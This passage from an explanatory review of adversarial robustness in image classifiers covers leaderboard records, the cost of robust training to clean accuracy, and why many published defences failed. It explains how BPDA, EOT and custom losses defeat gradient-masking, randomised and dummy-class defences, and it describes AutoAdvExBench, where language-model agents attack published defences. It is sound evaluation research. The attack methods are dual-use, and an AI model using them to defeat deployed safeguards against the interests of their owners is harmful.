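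According to the formulas, earlier leading networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them. The team tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters, compared with the previous record holder's 267 million, on more images with the same computing budget. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for the larger one.

### The current records

In April 2026, the WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. A version with the MeanSparse component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced that to 73.10%. The record robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, but the top entry has not changed since 2024.

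On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the highest RobustBench entry included in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The model is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse added. Its robust accuracy may be too high, since adapted attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It may also not be the best published result. In 2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reported new ImageNet records under AutoAttack for ViT-g, a much larger transformer trained on the web-scale DataComp-1B dataset.

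Widely used systems are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image models to make pictures that several leading commercial vision-language models misread. Their paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, calls visual robustness "largely unsolved".

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel tried to find this missing figure for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench by looking up the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, or a related architecture when he found none. Two networks had no usable match.

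| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 networks) |

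The matches are approximate for 94 of the 184 networks, and for 28 of the 38 on CIFAR-100. They can be rough. For example, Bunzel uses the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The exact matches are better evidence, but there are only ten on CIFAR-100. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables, which agree with RobustBench. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the table gives a mean of 87.49%.

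Even exactly matched networks come from different teams and use different training recipes and sometimes different data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a cleaner comparison because it applies both ordinary and adversarial training to the same three transformers on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10%, close to the ImageNet gap in *VanillaBench*.

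These means include networks from as early as 2018, and recent ones do better. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 86.99% to 91.42%. For someone choosing a network today, a comparison with its ordinary counterpart is more useful than these averages, which poorly represent the newest models.

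### Why robustness costs accuracy

One explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is that the most accurate classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. According to Bunzel, Tsipras and colleagues concluded from their analysis that the trade-off is inherent for this kind of reason.

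Suppose a linear model predicts a label, +1 or −1, from 101 inputs. The first input is strong. It is also either +1 or −1, and it equals the label 95% of the time. The other 100 are weak. Each averages 0.2 in the direction of the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so one alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance. Together they are much more informative, and the most accurate linear model, which uses all 101 inputs, is right about 99% of the time.

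An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.4 can shift each weak input's average from 0.2 in the right direction to 0.2 in the wrong one, which lowers the model's accuracy to about 6%. But a change of 0.4 cannot turn the strong input from +1 to a negative number, so a model that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training should find that model, which is 4 points less accurate on clean inputs but 89 points more accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because using the weak inputs lowers accuracy under attack however well the model has learned them.

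A second explanation is that learning to be robust needs more data. The network must classify correctly across the whole region around each image, and 50,000 images may be too few to learn where those regions should end. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues for this explanation, and their own results are consistent with it. If it is correct, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as data improve.

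On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks have recovered much of the clean accuracy they used to lose. In the table of synthetic images above, clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 93.25% while robust accuracy also rose. For the smaller WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A network adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, so the loss in clean accuracy is just over 2 points. The true loss is probably larger, because the ordinary network was trained without synthetic images and might have improved with them. Compared with Bunzel's 96.0% baseline for the same architecture, the loss is about 3.6 points.

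So lack of data seems to account for much of the original loss on CIFAR-10. Non-robust features may account for the rest, but these figures don't show whether they do, because better images might reduce the loss further.

Other results suggest that the loss of clean accuracy depends on the perturbation budget and the architecture. *RobustART* (2021) tried adversarial training on ImageNet with a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual 4/255. This training raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. Such a small budget leaves most useful patterns intact, so the gain does not show that models could become robust at 4/255 without losing clean accuracy.

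Developers can also combine two networks. MixedNUTS, a system on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-152 with those of a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 95.19% and its robust accuracy is 69.71%. RobustBench lists a robust network with the same WideResNet architecture and amount of data at 93.25% and 70.69%. Compared with that network, MixedNUTS gains about 2 points of clean accuracy and loses about 1 point of robust accuracy, and it has to run both of its networks on every image.

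### Protection against other norms

All of these figures are for attacks in the norm used in training. Robustness in one norm also guarantees some robustness in others. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, cannot change any single value by more than 8/255, so an image that is robust at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is also robust to that perturbation. But the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is about 16 times as large and would let an attacker change four colour values by about 64/255 each. Conversely, robustness to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

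Training against attacks bounded in one norm can also make a model less robust to attacks bounded in another. The linear case shows how. An attacker with budget ε can change a linear model's score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes in an ℓ∞ attack, the weight vector's Euclidean length in an ℓ2 attack, or the largest single magnitude in an ℓ1 attack. Suppose two linear models, one with 100 weights of 1 and the other with 4 weights of 5, give the same image the same score.

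| | 100 weights of 1 | 4 weights of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ℓ∞ change | 100ε | 20ε |
| Worst ℓ2 change | 10ε | 10ε |
| Worst ℓ1 change | ε | 5ε |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the second model, which relies on a few inputs. An ℓ1 attacker can put the whole perturbation budget into one of those inputs, so the second model is five times as exposed to ℓ1 attacks as the first.

For each deep network, testers have to measure how much protection carries over to attacks not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that it depends on the architecture. Among the ImageNet networks they tested, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, was the most robust to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, while vision transformers were the most robust to attacks they had not trained on. A developer who ranked the networks only by ℓ∞ robustness would have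 missed the better choice for an unknown attacker. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, runs ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞, on the grounds that a test in one norm can hide a network's worst failures.

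## Why have so many robustness claims turned out wrong?

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, so the strength of a robustness claim depends on how hard the tester tried to refute it. Developers tend to test their own defences, and they have little reason to keep looking for a successful attack after a favourable result. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

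A frequent cause is gradient masking, and a very simple defence is enough to produce it.

### Rounding the inputs

Suppose a developer changes the two-input model from the PGD example so that it rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before computing the score. This removes any perturbation too small to change the rounded values. The input (0.60, 0.40) still has a score of 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.30.

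PGD needs the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. Changing x₁ from 0.63 to 0.631 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the loss does not change and the slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere else too, except at cut-offs such as 0.5, where the rounded value jumps and no slope exists. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Unless that point is already adversarial, the tester records the input as robust.

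But the budget of 0.12 lets the attacker reach (0.48, 0.52), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6) and scores −0.30. Without rounding, the worst allowed score was −0.06, so the defence has stopped the attack but made the worst case worse.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a fix called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model, including the rounding, to get the score and the loss. In the backward pass, which finds the slopes, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that approximates it. Rounding changes a value by at most 0.1 here, so a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1, is close enough. At the random start in the table below, the true slopes of the loss are both zero, but the replacement gives −0.85 for x₁ and +0.43 for x₂. PGD therefore lowers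 x₁ and raises x₂, by 0.08 at each step as before.

| Stage | Input | Rounded input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.63, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| After step 1 | (0.55, 0.43) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| After step 2, projected | (0.48, 0.51) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.30 |

The first step has no effect on the model, but it moves both values closer to a cut-off, and the second step moves them across it.

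Slopes from a smooth stand-in are only approximately right, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues also found that the stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too means searching for adversarial examples of a different model, and when they tried this, the attack became far less effective against one defence and useless against another.

The same trick works on much more complicated defences. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable images before classifying it. The computation is so long that gradients vanish or explode during backpropagation. Its developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients with BPDA and lowered the accuracy to 9%.

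### Averaging over randomness

Some defences alter each image at random before classifying it. The gradients then differ from one run to the next, so an attacker who follows the gradients from a single run is attacking a version of the model that may never occur again. The attacker can fix this by averaging the gradients over many random draws before each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

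Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel averages 0.1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is normally distributed, one run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs gives it 67% of the time, and averaging 400 runs gives it 98% of the time. An attacker can therefore defeat the defence by averaging enough runs, although this makes the attack slower.

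Xie and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

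A defence may combine both obstacles. Guo and colleagues tried five ways of transforming an image, including coarse rounding of the pixel values and JPEG compression. Their best versions, which also used randomness, kept more than 60% accuracy under attack. BPDA alone defeated the rounding and the compression, and BPDA combined with EOT reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0%.

### The re-tests

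Guo's and Xie's defences were among nine at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues tested all nine under the developers' own threat models. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven was a detector of adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defence. The other two papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

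Adversarial training helps little if the attack used in training is weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

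Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already undergone some adaptive test, but the new attacks substantially lowered the robust accuracy of all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

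The mistakes were mostly in method. Developers often tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without asking how the attack needed to change. Some attacks used a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even finding its exact maximum could have produced an image that the model still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

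Croce and Hein made the largest of these comparisons when they introduced AutoAttack. They tested 49 deterministic models, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the developers had used an attack that required much more computation, with 180 restarts. The median drop was about 4 points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points and 8 of those lost more than 30. In the worst case, a network for handwritten digits went from a reported 64.25% to zero. Nine randomised models also did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

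Robustness claims have been wrong in two different ways. Adversarially trained networks typically lost a few points of robust accuracy when retested, because the original attacks had missed some adversarial examples. For instance, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The large drops mostly came from defences whose apparent robustness depended on a weakness in the attack.

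None of these studies used a random sample of published defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, and Croce and Hein depended on developers who released or shared their models or code. The counts therefore cannot give the exact proportion of wrong claims, but they show that publication at a leading conference was weak evidence that a reported robustness figure was right, even when the paper included an adaptive test.

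### How to recognise a failed test

Several results are impossible, or nearly so, if a white-box attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- **One large step does better than many small ones.** An attack with many steps should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** AutoAttack's reliability warning is based on this sign.
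- **Some images survive an unlimited budget.** With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.** Random search is normally far weaker.
- **A much larger budget does not increase the attack's success.** A larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed.

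PGD on the rounding model would fail the unlimited-budget test, because it leaves the input unchanged at any budget. The thermometer encoding paper's own results contained a warning sign. Its white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for a different network left only 67%.

A tester may see from these signs that something is wrong without knowing where. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that monitors an attack for six specific faults, each with its own fix.

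| Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance of the input | Average over many draws (EOT) |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model gets right | Return the best point found |
| Over the last ten steps, the loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or a larger step size |
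| The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the full defence | Include every component of the defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The fault in the third row is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks. Anyone who relied on that code could have found an adversarial example and then thrown it away.

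As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either. They then applied two versions of APGD, AutoAttack's adaptive-step form of PGD, to six recently published robust classifiers. On all six, the attack failed on at least one in five of the images checked, even with an unlimited budget. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The indicator shows that the attacks can get stuck on these networks, but not how much the measured robust accuracy is too high. A result can also be wrong even if none of the six indicators fires. Pintor and colleagues compare their program to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that none remain.

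Athalye and colleagues also recommend habits that make mistakes easier for others to find. Developers should state the attacker's budget and level of knowledge, give a figure for the robustness they claim, and publish the code and the trained model. They should design the adaptive attack once the defence is complete, and a new one if the defence changes, much as they would hold back a test set until training is over. Limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps is not a defence, because a model that only takes longer to attack isn't more robust.

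Such advice has had a limited effect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned it into detailed guidelines in 2019, but Pintor and colleagues say that developers have mostly neglected these because they are hard to apply. Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness.

### Dummy classes

A more recent defence adds a dummy class for every real one. A CIFAR-10 network computes 20 scores instead of 10, including one for "cat" and one for "dummy cat". The developers train it to label ordinary cat photographs "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat". If either score is the highest, the system answers "cat".

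Suppose an image of a cat has scores of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". A standard attack tries to raise any other score above the score for "cat". "Dummy cat" is the easiest to raise because training has encouraged that response. The attack might end with scores of 4, 6 and 3, but the system would still answer "cat" because it treats "dummy cat" as "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to raise the score for "dog" or another animal above both cat scores.

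Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that does this. Its loss has one term for the true class and one for that class's dummy, and at each step the attack gives more weight to whichever has the higher score. The table compares DAWA with AutoAttack on three versions of the defence, each combined with a different form of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255.

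| Training method used with dummy classes | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, DAWA | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

These DAWA figures come from runs of 1,000 steps, against AutoAttack's 4,900. On the PGD version for CIFAR-10, a simpler form of DAWA beat AutoAttack's result after three steps. (A figure caption in the paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for that version, also a difference of about 30 points.) AutoAttack's extra steps helped little because all four of its attacks had the wrong objective.

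Pintor and colleagues had already found a similar problem with deep neural rejection, a defence with an extra class for suspected attacks. PGD sometimes got stuck in that class, and changing the loss and taking more steps lowered the measured robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Yet dummy classes still looked like an advance under AutoAttack, which uses the same losses for every defence.

### MeanSparse

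A defence can also mask gradients just enough to gain a few places on a leaderboard. MeanSparse, a component added to a network after training, replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself. The theory is that these small variations matter little to clean accuracy but carry much of the effect of a perturbation. Within the range of values that it replaces, the component's slope is zero, as with rounding.

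An adapted attack, APGD with BPDA, lowered MeanSparse's scores on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures imply a gain of 1.57 points over the same network without the component, but the adapted attack turned this into a loss of 0.61 points. On CIFAR-100, the listed score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, which turned a gain of 2.11 points into a loss of 0.42.

The drops were small because both networks had already undergone adversarial training, and the robustness from that training remained.

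### Can a standard attack be enough?

Croce and Hein's re-test gives considerable support to using a standard attack, since AutoAttack had the same settings for all 49 models. Tramèr and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in the same year, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Some of their techniques worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

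Pintor and colleagues tested seven defences that earlier researchers had broken or that had similar weaknesses, attacking 100 images for each. The middle column below gives the lower result from two standard attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the DLR loss. The last column gives the result after the researchers repaired the faults that their indicators revealed.

| Defence | Original attack | Standard attacks | Repaired attack |
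|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |

On the first four, the standard attacks were about as good as the repaired one, so a developer who had run them would not have published the original figure. On the last three, they left far too many images looking robust. An effective attack needed averaging to handle the random transformations and a stand-in gradient to handle the JPEG defence. In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change to the image can switch whole groups of outputs on or off and make the gradient useless. Full AutoAttack also includes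 Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and might have come closer to the repaired attack on these three.

A standard attack is thus useful for catching ordinary mistakes but unreliable for confirming that an unusual defence works. Its reliability may also decline as more people use it. If many developers test their defences with AutoAttack and publish the ones that score well, the published defences will include a disproportionate number whose weaknesses AutoAttack misses, even if nobody set out to exploit it. In RobustBench's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invite outside adaptive tests so that new defences do not become overadapted to AutoAttack.

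Programs can automate part of the work. Liu and colleagues' program, for instance, combines attacks already in AutoAttack. But to break the dummy-class defence, someone had to understand how it produced its predictions and write a new loss to match.

A language model might be able to do that too. Carlini and colleagues' benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, gives an AI agent a defence's paper and code, and asks it for altered images that the defended model gets wrong. To build it, the researchers searched over 600,000 papers and selected 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. An outsider would therefore struggle even to start re-testing most of these defences.

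The benchmark has 51 implementations of those 46 defences, plus 24 that Google had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course on evaluating robustness. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. A stronger model did worse on the exercises (54%) but better on the real implementations (21%), so success on tidy code is a poor predictor of success on the code that researchers publish.

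Some of the 46 defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. But giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results, so it probably lacked the skill to implement the attack. A successful attack does not always refute the original paper, because the benchmark may use a simplified version of the defence or poorly chosen settings.

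These results don't show whether adaptive attacks will continue to need human experts. Language models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current agent could do. Even an agent that usually fails can be useful to a tester, who can check its attacks just by running the model being tested on the altered images.

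## What does a correct robust-accuracy figure leave out?

Suppose a tester has found every adversarial example within the budget, so a network's robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 is correct. That figure still does not show the network's robust accuracy at 4/255 or 12/255, whether an attacker could fool it by recoloring four pixels, or whether the original labels still fit the images that fooled it.

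### One budget out of many

For each test image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong, with d(x) = 0 if the model is wrong already. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

A leaderboard reports robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget ε, which is one point on the robustness-perturbation curve. The full curve plots robust accuracy against ε, starting near clean accuracy, and can only fall as ε grows.

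Two invented models, tested on the same five images, show what robust accuracy at a single perturbation size can leave out. Distances are in brightness levels, so 8 means 8/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(x), model A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| d(x), model B | 3 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 18 |

Counting the images with distances above each budget gives the two curves.

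| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Model A has perfect robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8 levels but fails on every image at 12, while model B has the same accuracy at both budgets. The area under each model's curve of robust accuracy against budget equals the average of d(x), the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x. This average is 10 levels for A and 12 for B, so B withstands larger changes on average. Carlini and colleagues call the mean or median distance the most useful single number for attacks that have no fixed budget.

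The ranking of real networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and four kinds of robust training. At a budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the highest robust accuracy of the four, at 62%. At 8/255 it had the lowest, at 8%, while a network trained with a different robust loss had 27%. On two other datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the curves of robust accuracy against budget bent at about the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries only slightly beyond the required distance, as with model A in the example.

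In a check of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for the commonly used budgets. Researchers usually argue that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget, but that argument would support many other budgets equally well.

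Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, repeated the comparison with newer networks. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget changed.

Changes of rank can make small differences look large. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies within 1.6 points of one another, so a small change could move any of them several places. The networks were trained against different norms, which makes their curves more likely to cross. The researchers report only one pair whose order reversed at an ℓ∞ budget above the standard one. Most of the reordering under that norm presumably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

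### Ranking whole curves

Minimum-norm attacks give only upper bounds on d(x), and different attacks give the tightest bound on different images. A tester can therefore run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. These distances give the attack frontier, a curve showing the lowest robust accuracy that the attacks can establish at each budget.

The idea comes from AttackBench, a benchmark that tests attacks instead of defences. It gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and scores how close the attack comes to the frontier. Suppose model B's distances above are the frontier. The frontier's curve reaches zero at 20 levels, and the area under it is 12. An attack that never worked would leave an area of 20 over the same range, so the frontier removes 8. If another attack finds perturbations that average 14 levels, with none above 20, it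 leaves an area of 14 and removes 6. Its score, called optimality, is 6/8, or 75%.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise results for 102 attacks on nine networks. The same attack could be strong or weak depending on the implementation. APGD, the adaptive-step attack in AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts.

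Running a whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations that need less. Their program repeatedly adds the run that gains the most optimality per pass, up to 12,000 passes per image. On 13 networks not used to choose the combinations, these matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve for 12 networks under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets alone, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average.

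They then rank the defences with a Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest d(x) that any defence in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model, the defence frontier, which is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. The DOI is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the frontier's. Because each area is an average distance,

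DOI = average d(x) for this defence / average of the largest d(x) for each image

In the example, the largest distances are 9, 20, 14, 10 and 18, which average 14.2. Model A's DOI is 10/14.2, or 70%, and model B's is 12/14.2, or 85%. B therefore ranks first on the index, without anyone choosing a budget. But someone who knew that attackers could change each value by at most 8 levels should still choose A. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

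A DOI also depends on which models and attacks are in the pool. If a third model had a distance of 30 on image 1, the frontier's average would rise to 18.4, and the scores of A and B would fall to 54% and 65% although neither model had changed. Their order would stay the same because both scores have the same denominator. A new attack could reverse the order if it found much smaller perturbations for B than for A. Scionis and colleagues use only white-box, gradient-based attacks in their pool, and they warn that it does not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients.

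### Changes that the norm does not cover

Even a full curve describes only one norm. Scionis and colleagues calculated a separate DOI for each of four norms, and the table shows where four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks ranked.

| Network | Norm used in training | Rank, ℓ0 | Rank, ℓ1 | Rank, ℓ2 | Rank, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong (TRADES) | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
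| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Gowal's network had a robust accuracy of about 67% against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 but only about 8% against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 length of about 96, eight times that budget, but spreads the change thinly over the whole image. An attacker who can paint over a few pixels could therefore easily fool the ℓ∞ leader. RobustBench's rankings cover only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so a developer would not have learned of this weakness from them.

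Robustness under one norm doesn't always conflict with robustness under another. On ImageNet, three of the networks by Singh, Croce and Hein ranked in the top four of ten under every norm tested, although they were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not guarantee that a model can handle shifted or rotated images, because moving an image can change its pixels by far more than 8 levels. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full 255 levels, yet the image looks the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can also cause large changes in pixels near sharp edges. A developer has to test for shifts and rotations separately.

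Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. (One of them is Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to begin research on small perturbations.) They describe five kinds of attacker:

- One must alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original.
- Another may alter a given input however he likes, as long as the content survives.
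- A third may supply any input that would not look suspicious to a person.
- A fourth may supply any input that carries a certain payload, such as a malicious program that still runs.
- The last may supply anything at all.

Most papers on defences assume something like the first attacker, but someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match is the second kind. He has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but his viewers want him to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. Pirates already crop the picture or re-film a television screen. In another example from Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker hides a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement, which has to sound innocent but does not have to resemble any particular recording. They conclude that the defence papers they criticise study toy games unrelated to any specific security problem. They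 exempt some older work on spam, which also limited how much an attacker could change but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

Small budgets are a necessary first test only for attackers who can make such slight changes, though they are usually defended as necessary in general. The pirate can alter every pixel of his stream, so low robust accuracy is evidence that he could evade the software meant to detect him. Someone who can only hold a printed sign in front of a camera has much less control over individual pixels, so a low score is weaker evidence that he would succeed. The model with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy did poorly under other norms, which suggests that a high score is also not enough to tell which of two models would better recognise a cropped broadcast.

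### Images that no longer match their labels

Robust accuracy is also measured on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the right answer. For example, a picture of a horse should still show a horse after any change of up to 8 levels. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this assumption sometimes fails.

The research group's best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the group gave each of those altered images one of the ten labels and marked their confidence as low or high. Later they did the same for the originals. They had unlimited time, but their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labeled 44% of the altered images correctly.

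On average, the three raters labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. From this, the team estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Some of that 10% must be rater error, because the raters also mislabelled some of the original images.

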